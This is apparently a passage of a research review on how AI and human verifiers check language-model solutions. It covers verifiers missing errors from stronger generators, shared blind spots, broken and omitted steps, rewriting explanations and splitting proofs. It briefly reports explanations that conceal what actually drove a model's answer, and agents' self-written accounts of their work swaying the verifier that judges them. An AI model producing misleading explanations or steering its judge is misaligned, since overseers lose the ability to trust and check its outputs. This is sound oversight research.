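If verifiers rely on visible inconsistencies, they should do worse on solutions from generators that produce fewer of them. *Variation in Verification* tested this with 15 models, each used as both generator and verifier, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Unlike the verifiers in Tu and colleagues' study, these saw the full solution and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

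The stronger the generator, the fewer of its wrong answers the verifiers rejected. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Differences in the problems do not explain the gap, since the comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Self-contradictions, basic errors and missing final answers all count as surface errors in the paper, and together they became rarer as generators improved. (Training on people's ratings can also make errors harder to detect.)

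In one example, Qwen2.5-72B caught a wrong solution that contradicted itself but accepted one that was consistent. The problem asks how likely the sum is to be even if two people each pick one of the first six primes at random. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, which gives 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added all of them together, including the odd sums, and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 but calculated everything else consistently from there. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this wrong answer even though it could solve the problem, since nothing in GPT-4o's solution prompted it to do so.

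Tu and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V3.1 show how much a stronger generator's reasoning can raise the acceptance rate. The table gives the share of its answers to Natural Questions that each verifier accepted, first without the reasoning and then with it.

| Verifier | Answers by Qwen3-8B (23.2% right) | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 46.6% → 94.2% |
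| Qwen3-14B | 58.0% → 84.0% | 54.2% → 95.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.8% → 93.2% | 61.0% → 98.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 52.8% → 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 46.0% → 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 48.8% → 69.8% |

DeepSeek's reasoning raised the acceptance rate of every verifier, including the three that had become stricter when given Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The same happened on GSM8K. The experiment does not show which property of the reasoning caused this, because DeepSeek's text may differ from Qwen3-8B's in length and style as well as coherence.

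How much a stronger verifier helps depends on the difficulty of the problem. Across all problems in *Variation in Verification*, models that were better at solving problems were also better at verifying answers. The relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% however capable the verifier was. Two models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, also rejected fewer wrong answers as generators got stronger. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures will differ for newer models.

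### Blind spots that the verifier shares

A verifier that has learned the same falsehood as the generator will accept it in any format. *Verification Mirage* (2026) looked for this in medical image questions. Six models judged the same wrong answers, including some of their own, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, a verifier's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

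*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found a similar pattern using *d′*, a measure of skill from signal detection theory. A model scored 1.78 on its own wrong answers, 2.57 on plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, and 5.08 on answers to a different question. Part of this gap probably reflects difficulty, because the model's own errors come from questions it got wrong, whereas it seems to have known the answer to most of those in the other comparisons.

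Blind spots that a verifier shares with the solver can't explain why adding reasoning makes the verifier more lenient, since it has the same gaps in its knowledge either way. When DeepSeek-V3.1 checked its own answers without the reasoning, it accepted only 18% of the wrong ones, so it was not blind to most of these errors. When it also saw its own reasoning, it accepted 94%. GPT-4o, which comes from a different model family, shifted almost as far.

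Language models often fail to find the error in a wrong solution even when they are given a correct one, which suggests that missing knowledge is not the main obstacle. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models wrong solutions to math problems and asked for the first wrong step. On 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o found it 54.5% of the time without help and 63.6% of the time with a correct solution. On 2,077 solutions to harder problems, its score rose from 39.3% to 43.7%. LearnLM-1.5-Pro, the best model when given a correct solution, scored 64.1% on the grade-school problems and 49.7% on the harder ones. Guessing would have scored about 18% and 10%, respectively.

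Part of the difficulty seems to be comparing two arguments that use different methods. Most models did better when they first rewrote the correct solution to follow the student's method, with Llama3-70B improving from 49.5% to 61.3% on the easier set. A model's ability to solve a problem barely predicted whether it would find the mistake. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, did worse on the easier set with the correct solution (30.4%) than without it (45.0%), although on the harder set having it raised the score from 21.9% to 28.5%. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B-Math's rewrite of the correct solution kept the student's first mistake and added false steps later to reach the right final answer.

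These scores measure how well the models locate the error in a solution they were told is wrong. A verifier with a reference answer can usually reject a wrong final answer without locating the error, but a verifier that has only an explanation must locate it, which is harder.

### Broken steps and missing steps

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, measured how well verifiers notice a single invalid step in an otherwise sound argument. They started with 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. In each, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the step before. Three verifiers then did two tasks. In one, they saw the solution up to and including the altered step and said whether that step followed. In the other, they saw the whole solution and either named the faulty step or reported that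 there was none. They also did both tasks on the unaltered solutions, to measure false alarms.

| Verifier | Single step: breaks noticed | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: breaks noticed | Whole solution: false alarms | Whole solution: exact step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
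| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The verifiers reported a problem in about nine out of ten flawed solutions, but also in roughly half of the sound ones. If a reported problem counts as a rejection, o4-mini's balanced accuracy falls from about 91% on single steps to 77% on whole solutions, and GPT-4.1's falls from 86% to 67%. Asking a model to name a faulty step may encourage it to find one.

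False alarms also help explain why these figures differ from those in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, where verifiers missed altered numbers in the middle of a solution. Those verifiers rarely rejected a solution, altered or not, unless its final answer was wrong. The solutions they checked were also much longer, typically thousands of words, and each edit changed a single number, whereas Mittal and Arike's edits deliberately broke the logic.

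The altered steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols, on average, than those it missed. A verifier can compare symbols directly with the earlier steps, whereas a sentence in ordinary language can sound reasonable even if it doesn't follow from them.

Missing steps were harder to notice than broken ones. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the verifiers to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% gone, the verifiers' average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3, while GPT-4.1, which could see what had been removed, gave a reference rating of 2.2. The verifiers' ratings also ranked solutions poorly by completeness, and their correlation with the reference was at most 0.33. Somewhat high ratings are reasonable, because a capable verifier can fill in an obvious step and the remaining steps were all correct. The reference is also only another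 model's rating.

*Critical or Compliant?* likewise found that omissions were the hardest flaw for both people and models to detect. When the same verifier checked the same reasoning five times, it did not notice omissions consistently. A contradiction or an invented fact appears in the text, but to notice an omission the verifier has to know what should have been there. This is why the argument that 221 is prime is easy to accept when it never mentions 13.

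### When the explanation is not how the answer came about

An explanation can also be sound but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Mittal and Arike cite a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which biased prompts changed models' answers. The models' explanations justified the new answers but didn't mention the prompt's influence. A verifier can't see the bias from such an explanation.

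There is little evidence that an explanation is more persuasive just because it was written after the answer. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with images, justifications written afterwards misled verifiers about as often as the reasoning that came with the answer. The harm comes from what the justification leaves out. Reasoning that shows a generator hesitating between two dates gives the verifier a reason to check, but a justification written to support the chosen date may omit that hesitation. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that what AI agents write about their own work on website tasks can also sway the verifier that judges it.

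### Rejecting a right answer because its reasoning is flawed

A verifier that looks hard for flaws can make the opposite mistake and reject a right answer. Developers often train reasoning models only on whether the final answer is right, as Tu and colleagues point out, so a right answer can come with faulty reasoning. Rejecting it for that reason is an error if the task is to judge the answer, but correct if someone intends to reuse the argument, for example as a proof. When a paper has verifiers judge "the solution", it is not always clear whether that means the answer or the argument.

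After seeing the reasoning behind Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict from a correct acceptance to a rejection on 14% of all answers. It made the opposite change on about 18%, so its verdicts became slightly more accurate overall. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the verifiers' replies were partly random.

Verifiers sometimes reject a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is sound. In *Variation in Verification*, verifiers accepted fewer right answers as problems got harder, while the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so an error in their own solution could lead them to reject a right answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained an error of this kind. In one logic problem, the verifier agreed with the generator's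 reasoning but rejected its correct conclusion because the verifier had reached a different one.

A verifier should give a visible flaw in the reasoning less weight when more of the answers are right. Suppose that 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong answers have such a flaw. If 50 of 100 answers are right, rejecting every flawed answer is sensible because it removes 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If 94 of the 100 are right, the same rule rejects about 19 right answers and about 4 wrong ones.

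## Do better models or better wording make explanations easier to check?

A more capable generator makes fewer mistakes, but verifiers tend to reject a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. Rewriting an explanation in clearer language does little to help a model check it, and sometimes makes errors harder to catch. The helpful rewrites add something the explanation lacked, such as a comparison with other attempts or a fact-checker's notes. People are a partial exception, because a good layout can help them find errors even when the reasoning is unchanged.

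### A score for how much an explanation helps

Zhu and colleagues' score, balanced verifiability, is the average accuracy over four groups of answers, or cells. The verifier judges each answer twice. It first judges the bare answer after writing out its own working, and this verdict helps to place the answer in a cell. It then judges the answer with the explanation and must reply at once. Only the second verdict counts towards the score. Here is a made-up example with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

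| Answer | Verdict on the bare answer | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 70 | 63 (90%) |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| Wrong | Accepted | 12 | 3 (25%) |

The score is (90% + 70% + 75% + 25%) ÷ 4 = 65%, or 0.65, although 79 of the 100 verdicts are correct. As a group, the 12 wrong answers that the verifier accepted at first count as much as the 70 right answers it accepted.

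A verifier that accepts everything scores 0.5. So does one that ignores the explanation and repeats its first verdict, since it is always correct in two cells and always mistaken in the other two. Another way to write the score makes this visible:

score = ½ + ¼ × (first mistakes corrected − correct first verdicts spoiled)

Each term in the brackets is the share for right answers plus the share for wrong ones. In the example, the second verdicts corrected 70% of the first mistakes on right answers and 25% of those on wrong answers. They also made 10% and 25% of the correct verdicts incorrect, respectively, which gives 0.5 + ¼ × (0.95 − 0.35) = 0.65.

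Zhu and colleagues chose this pair of procedures because each came closest to how their student participants judged. But with this pair, the verifier can't work through the problem itself when it is given the explanation. If a verdict is worse with the explanation, the explanation may have misled the verifier, or the verifier may only have lacked room to reason. Comparisons between generators are therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

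### Accuracy rises, and wrong answers get harder to reject

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through their training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Fine-tuning on example responses teaches it to answer questions, and preference training then makes it more likely to give responses that raters prefer. The table shows Tulu's results on GSM8K, averaged over three verifiers. The last four columns give the share of correct second verdicts in each cell.

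| Stage | Accuracy | Score | Wrong, first accepted | Wrong, first rejected | Right, first rejected | Right, first accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 |
| Fine-tuned | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| Preference-trained | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
| Final release | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 |

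The paper's detailed results are more favourable than its summary, in which accuracy rises while verifiability stagnates or gets worse. Between the base model and the final release, the verifiability score rose for both models on all four benchmarks. Between fine-tuning and the final release, it rose in six of the eight cases and fell only on GSM8K.

The source of the gains supports the paper's concern. Verifiers became much better at accepting right answers, probably because base models write messy text that makes even correct work look doubtful. But over the same period, in all eight cases, they became worse at rejecting wrong answers that they had rejected without seeing the explanation.

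Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers harder to catch because it makes every response more fluent, which removes cues that a verifier could have used. For Tulu on GSM8K, the share of initially accepted wrong answers that verifiers later caught fell from 0.717 to 0.602. This drop is weak evidence on its own, because the paper reports three different values of that share (0.656, 0.506 and 0.424) for the same final model and benchmark. The results for wrong answers that verifiers initially rejected are more convincing, because performance on them fell in all eight cases at the preference-training stage, by 0.02 to 0.06.

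They then compared seven finished models. The table shows accuracy and score on three of the five benchmarks.

| Generator | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4%, 0.760 | 32.9%, 0.765 | 56.3%, 0.654 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9%, 0.804 | 46.5%, 0.764 | 62.4%, 0.629 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2%, 0.788 | 48.8%, 0.782 | 62.8%, 0.648 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7%, 0.627 | 78.7%, 0.765 | 71.6%, 0.539 |
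| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9%, 0.569 | 98.5%, 0.567 | 83.3%, 0.563 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2%, 0.640 | 90.3%, 0.833 | 77.1%, 0.590 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.8%, 0.653 | 98.0%, 0.516 | 71.2%, 0.639 |

The most accurate models tend to have the lowest scores. One exception is Llama 4 Maverick, which has the highest score on MATH500 despite an accuracy of 90.3%. Qwen3-8B is about as small as the first three models but still scores low on both mathematics benchmarks, so size does not explain the pattern.

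The low scores come from wrong answers. After reading DeepSeek-V3's explanations on GSM8K, verifiers accepted at least 95% of the right answers, whether they had first accepted or rejected them. But they rejected only 7% of the wrong answers they had first accepted, and they accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had first rejected.

Half of the score depends on very few wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 questions per benchmark, so an accuracy of 95.9% would leave about eight wrong answers to divide between two cells, and 98.5% would leave three.

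### Are the explanations worse, or are the errors harder?

A strong model gets easy questions right, so its mistakes come disproportionately from hard ones. Its errors would therefore be harder to catch even if its explanations were as clear as a weaker model's. The four cells control for this only roughly, because two wrong answers that the verifier accepted at first can differ greatly in difficulty.

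Some of the answers marked wrong may also be right. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, had many models answer questions from fifteen older benchmarks and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. One flawed GSM8K question mentions ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". On a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, models averaged 10.1 errors before the cleaning and 5.2 after it, so flawed questions or answer keys caused about half of the apparent errors. Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes 63% of the error cases it audited, across six physics benchmarks, to the benchmarks themselves.

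Faulty questions distort the results most for strong models, because the number of faulty questions stays the same while the number of real errors shrinks. The GSM8K figures imply about 16 spurious errors per 1,000 questions. If a weak model makes 200 real errors per 1,000 questions and a strong one makes 25, a verifier that rejects 75% of real errors and 5% of spurious ones will reject 70% of the weak model's "wrong" answers but only 48% of the strong model's, even though the verifier's skill and the quality of the explanations are the same. The actual gap on GSM8K is larger: averaged over the two wrong-answer cells, the share of correct verdicts is 68% for Llama3.1-8B and 17% for DeepSeek-V3. On these assumptions, faulty questions would explain less than half of that gap.

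*Variation in Verification* partly controlled for difficulty by comparing generators on shared problems, and found the same pattern. But a strong model may also give a more plausible wrong answer to the same problem. Neither study attached explanations from weak and strong generators to the same wrong answer, which would be a cleaner test. The best sign that the explanation itself matters is Tu and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4o rejected most of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers until it saw the reasoning.

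Another approach is to leave out errors. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected reasoning traces from twelve open models and kept only correct ones, on problems that all the large models had solved. They gave openings of increasing length from each trace to a much weaker model, with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and recorded whether it could finish the problem. They then averaged the results across lengths to score how useful each model's reasoning was to a weaker reader.

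More accurate generators tended to score somewhat lower, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for trace length. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, came eleventh out of twelve. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for the next-highest accuracy among the large models at 70%, came first and third, so a capable model can write reasoning that a weak one can use.

Roytburg and colleagues argue that a coherent trace may skip steps that only a strong reader can fill in. Although finishing a solution differs from checking one, they found some evidence that their score predicts how well weak verifiers check reasoning in mathematics and logic. The link was weaker for reasoning that depends on facts.

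Even if a strong model's explanations are harder to check, a weaker model is not necessarily the safer choice. DeepSeek-V3 got 4.1% of GSM8K answers wrong, so even a verifier that accepted every wrong answer would let through only 41 per 1,000 questions. OLMo2-7B got 24.6% wrong, and the verifiers would let through between 68 and 131 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, depending on how its errors divide between the two cells. Balanced verifiability doesn't account for how often a model is wrong, because it always gives wrong answers half the weight.

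A verifier can still narrow the gap between generators. In *Variation in Verification*, GPT-4o filtered answers to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Before filtering, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower than Gemma2-27B's. Among the answers GPT-4o accepted, the gap was 2.5 points, because the smaller model's errors were easier to filter out.

### Rewording an explanation and adding to it

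If fluent but uninformative text is part of the problem, a clearer version of the same explanation might solve it. Zhu and colleagues tested this on answers from Llama3.1-8B, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, the three models with the lowest accuracy on MATH500. Tulu rewrote each explanation without changing the final answer.

Three rewrites changed only the presentation. The "structured" version put one calculation, claim or deduction in each numbered step. The "professional" version used consistent terms and explicit connecting words, and the "simplified" version removed repetition and filler.

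Two others added new information. In "reflect-and-rephrase", Tulu compared the response with other attempts at the same question, noted where they disagreed, and rewrote the explanation to show the doubtful steps. In "oracle-rephrase", Tulu listed the claims in the explanation, the stronger model Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each one, and Tulu inserted a visible note wherever Claude found a claim incorrect or impossible to verify. The table shows the range of score changes across the three generators.

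| Rewrite | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | −0.003 to +0.028 | −0.040 to −0.015 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Structured | −0.010 to +0.030 | −0.047 to −0.017 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Simplified | −0.017 to +0.020 | −0.080 to −0.058 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.024 to +0.061 | +0.027 to +0.083 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
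| Oracle-rephrase | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

On GSM8K, the score fell for all nine combinations of generator and presentation change, mainly because verifiers caught fewer of the wrong answers they had accepted at first. The share they caught fell by 0.06 to 0.19. Simplifying the text also made verifiers reject more right answers, which suggests that it removed material they had been using. On the other benchmarks, the differences in score were small, and most were within the range that a new sample of questions might produce.

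A rewrite based only on the original explanation cannot add evidence, but it can make the existing evidence easier to find or leave some of it out. A tidier layout may not help a model verifier much, because the model already reads every word.

Comparing an answer with other attempts adds evidence, because a wrong calculation often comes out differently the next time. On GSM8K, the share of initially accepted wrong answers that verifiers later caught rose by 0.07 to 0.18 with reflect-and-rephrase. The method did not consistently help with factual questions. On TruthfulQA, whose questions lead models into confident mistakes, that share fell by 0.225 for Tulu's own answers. If a model repeats the same misconception in every attempt, the attempts will agree, and a rewrite that shows no disagreement may make the mistake look better supported.

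Claude's notes were more useful here. With them, the share of initially accepted wrong answers that were later caught on MMLU rose from 0.29 to 0.51 for Llama3.1-8B and from 0.40 to 0.59 for Tulu.

Both successful methods do part of the verifier's job. Reflect-and-rephrase prompts Tulu to judge whether the answer is likely to be wrong and which step is to blame, and oracle-rephrase passes on the judgements of Claude, a much stronger model. The paper doesn't compare oracle-rephrase with asking Claude directly whether the answer is right, so it is unclear whether putting Claude's notes into an explanation is better than using Claude as the verifier.

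Zhu and colleagues also tried to make explanations sound less certain when the generator was less confident. They measured confidence in three ways: the average probability the generator gave to the words of its response, a confidence score it stated, and the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. They then rewrote the least confident responses in hedged language, varying the share of responses rewritten from none to all.

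The best result usually came from hedging every response or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02. Hedging every response gives a verifier no way to tell one answer from another. If the generator could identify its likely errors, hedging only those responses should have worked best.

Zhu and colleagues found that selecting one of five responses by length, number of steps, confidence or the generator's own preference did not reliably help either. Picking the response the generator rated most likely to be true raised Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH500 by 4 points but lowered its verifiability score by 0.05.

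### Which formats help people find errors?

Layout has helped human checkers even when the reasoning stayed the same. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 125 participants each reviewed ten solutions to grade-school problems in one of four formats. The baseline was plain text, and the other three formats showed the same reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of pseudo-code or a diagram. Those three also had a summary of the problem beside the solution, matching colours for each quantity and buttons to move through the solution.

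Participants detected 73.5% of the errors in plain text, 80.6% with the highlighted steps, 82.5% with the pseudo-code and 85.6% with the diagram. The diagram was also the fastest format, at 58 seconds per question compared with 65 for plain text. A person can lose track of a number halfway through a paragraph, and colours and diagrams make it easier to follow. However, the solutions came from a pool of 450 flawed ones and only 50 sound ones, so the results are much stronger evidence about catching errors than about accepting correct work.

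*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) studied a different change, adding more structure to the reasoning itself. GPT-5 solved the same problems under six prompting methods, and 50 participants recruited in university classes checked the solutions. Some solutions were sound, and others contained one planted error. Participants had to point to the faulty step or say that there was none. The table's last column counts only cases where the participant named a step in a flawed solution.

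| Format | Chosen as most helpful (of 50) | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan followed by solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
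| Subproblems solved in order | 11 | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| General template applied to the problem | 7 | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

The remaining five participants saw no difference. More people preferred the planned format than any other, and more named the subproblem format as best for critical evaluation. Yet these two formats had the highest false alarm rates, at 19% and 21%, compared with 8% for plain reasoning. Lim and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to how well a format supports checking.

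There are too few false alarms to rank the formats, since 2 of 26 and 5 of 24 differ by only three judgements. Participants noticed between 92% and 96% of flawed solutions in every format, counting "I cannot determine" as noticing.

Readers found the faulty step 21 out of 22 times with plain reasoning and 12 out of 21 times with a plan, a difference that is harder to put down to chance. One possible reason is that a plan and its execution describe the same reasoning twice, so a reader could place the error in either one. But the subproblem format did almost as well as plain reasoning, so dividing up a solution does not always hide the error. The six methods also produced different text, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that wording and detail may account for some of the differences in results. This study is therefore a weaker test of presentation than the interface study, which kept the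 reasoning the same.

The effect of length is even less clear. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge GPT-5's responses to 15 critical-thinking questions. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact. The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length. The table gives estimated accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

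| Response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Correct | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Participants did best on medium-length responses, and the advantage was largest when the response was wrong. But Friedman and colleagues did not write short, medium and long versions of the same response, so the questions differed between length groups too. There were only seven wrong responses, an average of two or three per group, so one unusually easy question could produce the apparent advantage. The low accuracy on wrong responses is more striking than the effect of length, because the reasoning above each false conclusion supported the opposite answer. Some participants noticed the mismatch, but even in the medium-length group, participants accepted nearly half of the wrong responses.

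## Does it help to split a proof into parts that are checked one by one?

Splitting a proof into parts helps a language model find more of the proof's errors, but only if each part includes the assumptions it depends on and the whole proof is checked afterward. Barkallah and colleagues tested one version without the assumptions and another without the final check, and both did worse than checking the whole proof in a single call.

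The false argument that 221 is prime can be split into two parts. The first correctly concludes that 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 do not divide 221. The second infers from this that 221 is prime. That inference is valid only if every prime up to the square root of 221, about 14.9, has been ruled out, and the premise omits 13. The omission is easier to notice when the premise is next to the conclusion than in a paragraph of true remarks about 221.

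### Checking each step against its premises

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo number the facts in a question and the steps of its reasoning, and start each step by citing the statements it used. The same model then checked each step, given only the statements cited in that step. The table compares this method's average results over six sets of questions with those of two alternatives.

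| What the verifier sees | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary chain of reasoning, all at once | 97% | 93% | 52% |
| One step, with all earlier statements | 66% | 52% | 57% |
| One step, with only the cited premises | 85% | 46% | 69% |

Most of the improvement came from removing statements that a step did not need. Ling and colleagues suspect that these statements distract the verifier. Including a worked example of a check in the prompt mattered even more, as the last method scored only 53% without one.

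This scheme relies on the generator to cite its premises. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) add the citations afterwards. A model reads a finished solution and lists the earlier steps that each step needs. The verifier checks each step's calculation in isolation and its logic against those premises. Finally, an algorithm follows the links between steps and labels any sound step that relies on a faulty one as an inherited error.

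The table shows how often two verifiers correctly labelled steps in wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, first with the full solution in view and then with only the premises.

| Verifier | Sound steps | New errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97% → 89% | 61% → 75% | 12% → 58% |
| GPT-4o | 96% → 94% | 48% → 55% | 13% → 45% |

The gains are largest on inherited errors, where the algorithm assigns the label. These gains overstate the benefit for anyone who only has to accept or reject a solution, because the original error is already enough to reject it. The scoring also counted a miss when a verifier flagged an inherited error but called it a new one. The gains on new errors, 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o, are a better measure of the benefit.

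Verifiers also objected to correct steps more often when they saw only the premises instead of the full solution. In correct solutions to MATH problems, the share of steps that GPT-4o labelled correctly fell from 99% to 92%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 91% to 51%.

### Cutting a proof by length

A proof can also be divided without regard to its logic. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) give the verifier the whole proof but direct it to check a few lines at a time. In their best version, the verifier checks the entire proof, then each half, then each quarter. The method rejects the proof and stops as soon as one check reports an error.

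One test used 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems and counted a solution as right only if human graders had given it full marks. With one ordinary check, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the right proofs and about 34% of the wrong ones (the 34% is calculated from the reported scores). With up to seven checks of smaller and smaller pieces, it accepted 85% of the right proofs and 18% of the wrong ones.

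Part of this gain comes from rejecting a proof if any check flags an error. Suppose nine independent checks each have a 30% chance of detecting a certain error. A majority of them will detect it only about 10% of the time, but at least one will detect it 96% of the time. The same rule also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of correct proofs, the nine together will reject 37% of them.

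But dividing the proof also helped beyond the effect of the rule. With a similar number of tokens, checking smaller and smaller pieces was better at finding errors than repeatedly checking the whole proof. Huang and colleagues also used both methods to guide Gemini 3 Pro as it revised its solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model scored 22 points out of 42 with the divided checks and 17 with twelve repeated checks of the whole proof, even though the repeated checks used a third more tokens. Six problems are too few to show how large the advantage is.

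Some of the proofs that graders had marked correct but verifiers rejected were wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 such rejections by GPT-5. Nine of the proofs had a critical error that the graders had missed, nine had a minor error, and GPT-5's objection was baseless in the other two. For the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. Grading errors therefore explain part of the fall in the true acceptance rate for strong verifiers, but little of it for weak ones.

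### Step-by-step verdicts on Hard2Verify

A verifier can also give separate verdicts on each step within one call. Pandit and colleagues compared two ways of finding the first error in olympiad-level solutions from the Hard2Verify benchmark. They either asked the verifier to name the first wrong step, or asked for a verdict on every step and took the first one marked wrong. Asking about every step raised GPT-5's balanced accuracy from 71% to 77% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52% to 66%. But for 11 of the 23 models, it lowered the harmonic mean of the two rates that balanced accuracy averages, a measure that is low for a verifier that accepts nearly everything.

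Hard2Verify is a demanding test because strong models made its errors naturally. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians with access to the official solutions spent more than 500 hours labelling them. They marked a step as wrong if it used a lemma without enough justification, even if the lemma was true. By this standard, they marked 1,080 steps as right and 780 as wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no wrong steps.

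Pandit and colleagues also used the benchmark to test whether checking is easier than solving. They had each of the three generators verify its own solutions. For each problem, they then compared the share of steps the model had got right (the solve rate) with the share it labelled correctly as a verifier (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on nearly all problems, and they suggest that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the generator.

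However, the solve rate is an easy baseline to beat. A verifier that accepts every step agrees with the mathematicians on exactly the steps that are right, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. A verifier beats that rate if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. The result shows that these models check their own work better than a verifier that accepts everything, but it doesn't show that weaker models can check stronger ones.

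### How Pseudo-Formalization divides a proof

Barkallah and colleagues use the logic of a proof to decide where to divide it. Their method, Pseudo-Formalization, borrows the structure of formal proofs in languages such as Lean but keeps ordinary mathematical prose. One off-the-shelf model does all the work, in four stages:

1. **Translation.** The model rewrites the proof as modules, each with premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. Further calls compare the modules with the original and request a new translation if the meaning has changed.
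2. **Separate checking.** A new call checks each module. It sees the module and the statements of any other results that the module uses. It may assume that those results are true, but it must confirm that their conditions hold where the module applies them.
3. **Calibration.** A further call, the calibrator, compares the objections with the original proof and decides which ones are genuine. The user can tell it how strict to be about gaps and small slips.
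4. **Repetition.** The procedure runs several times, and the proof fails if any run finds an error.

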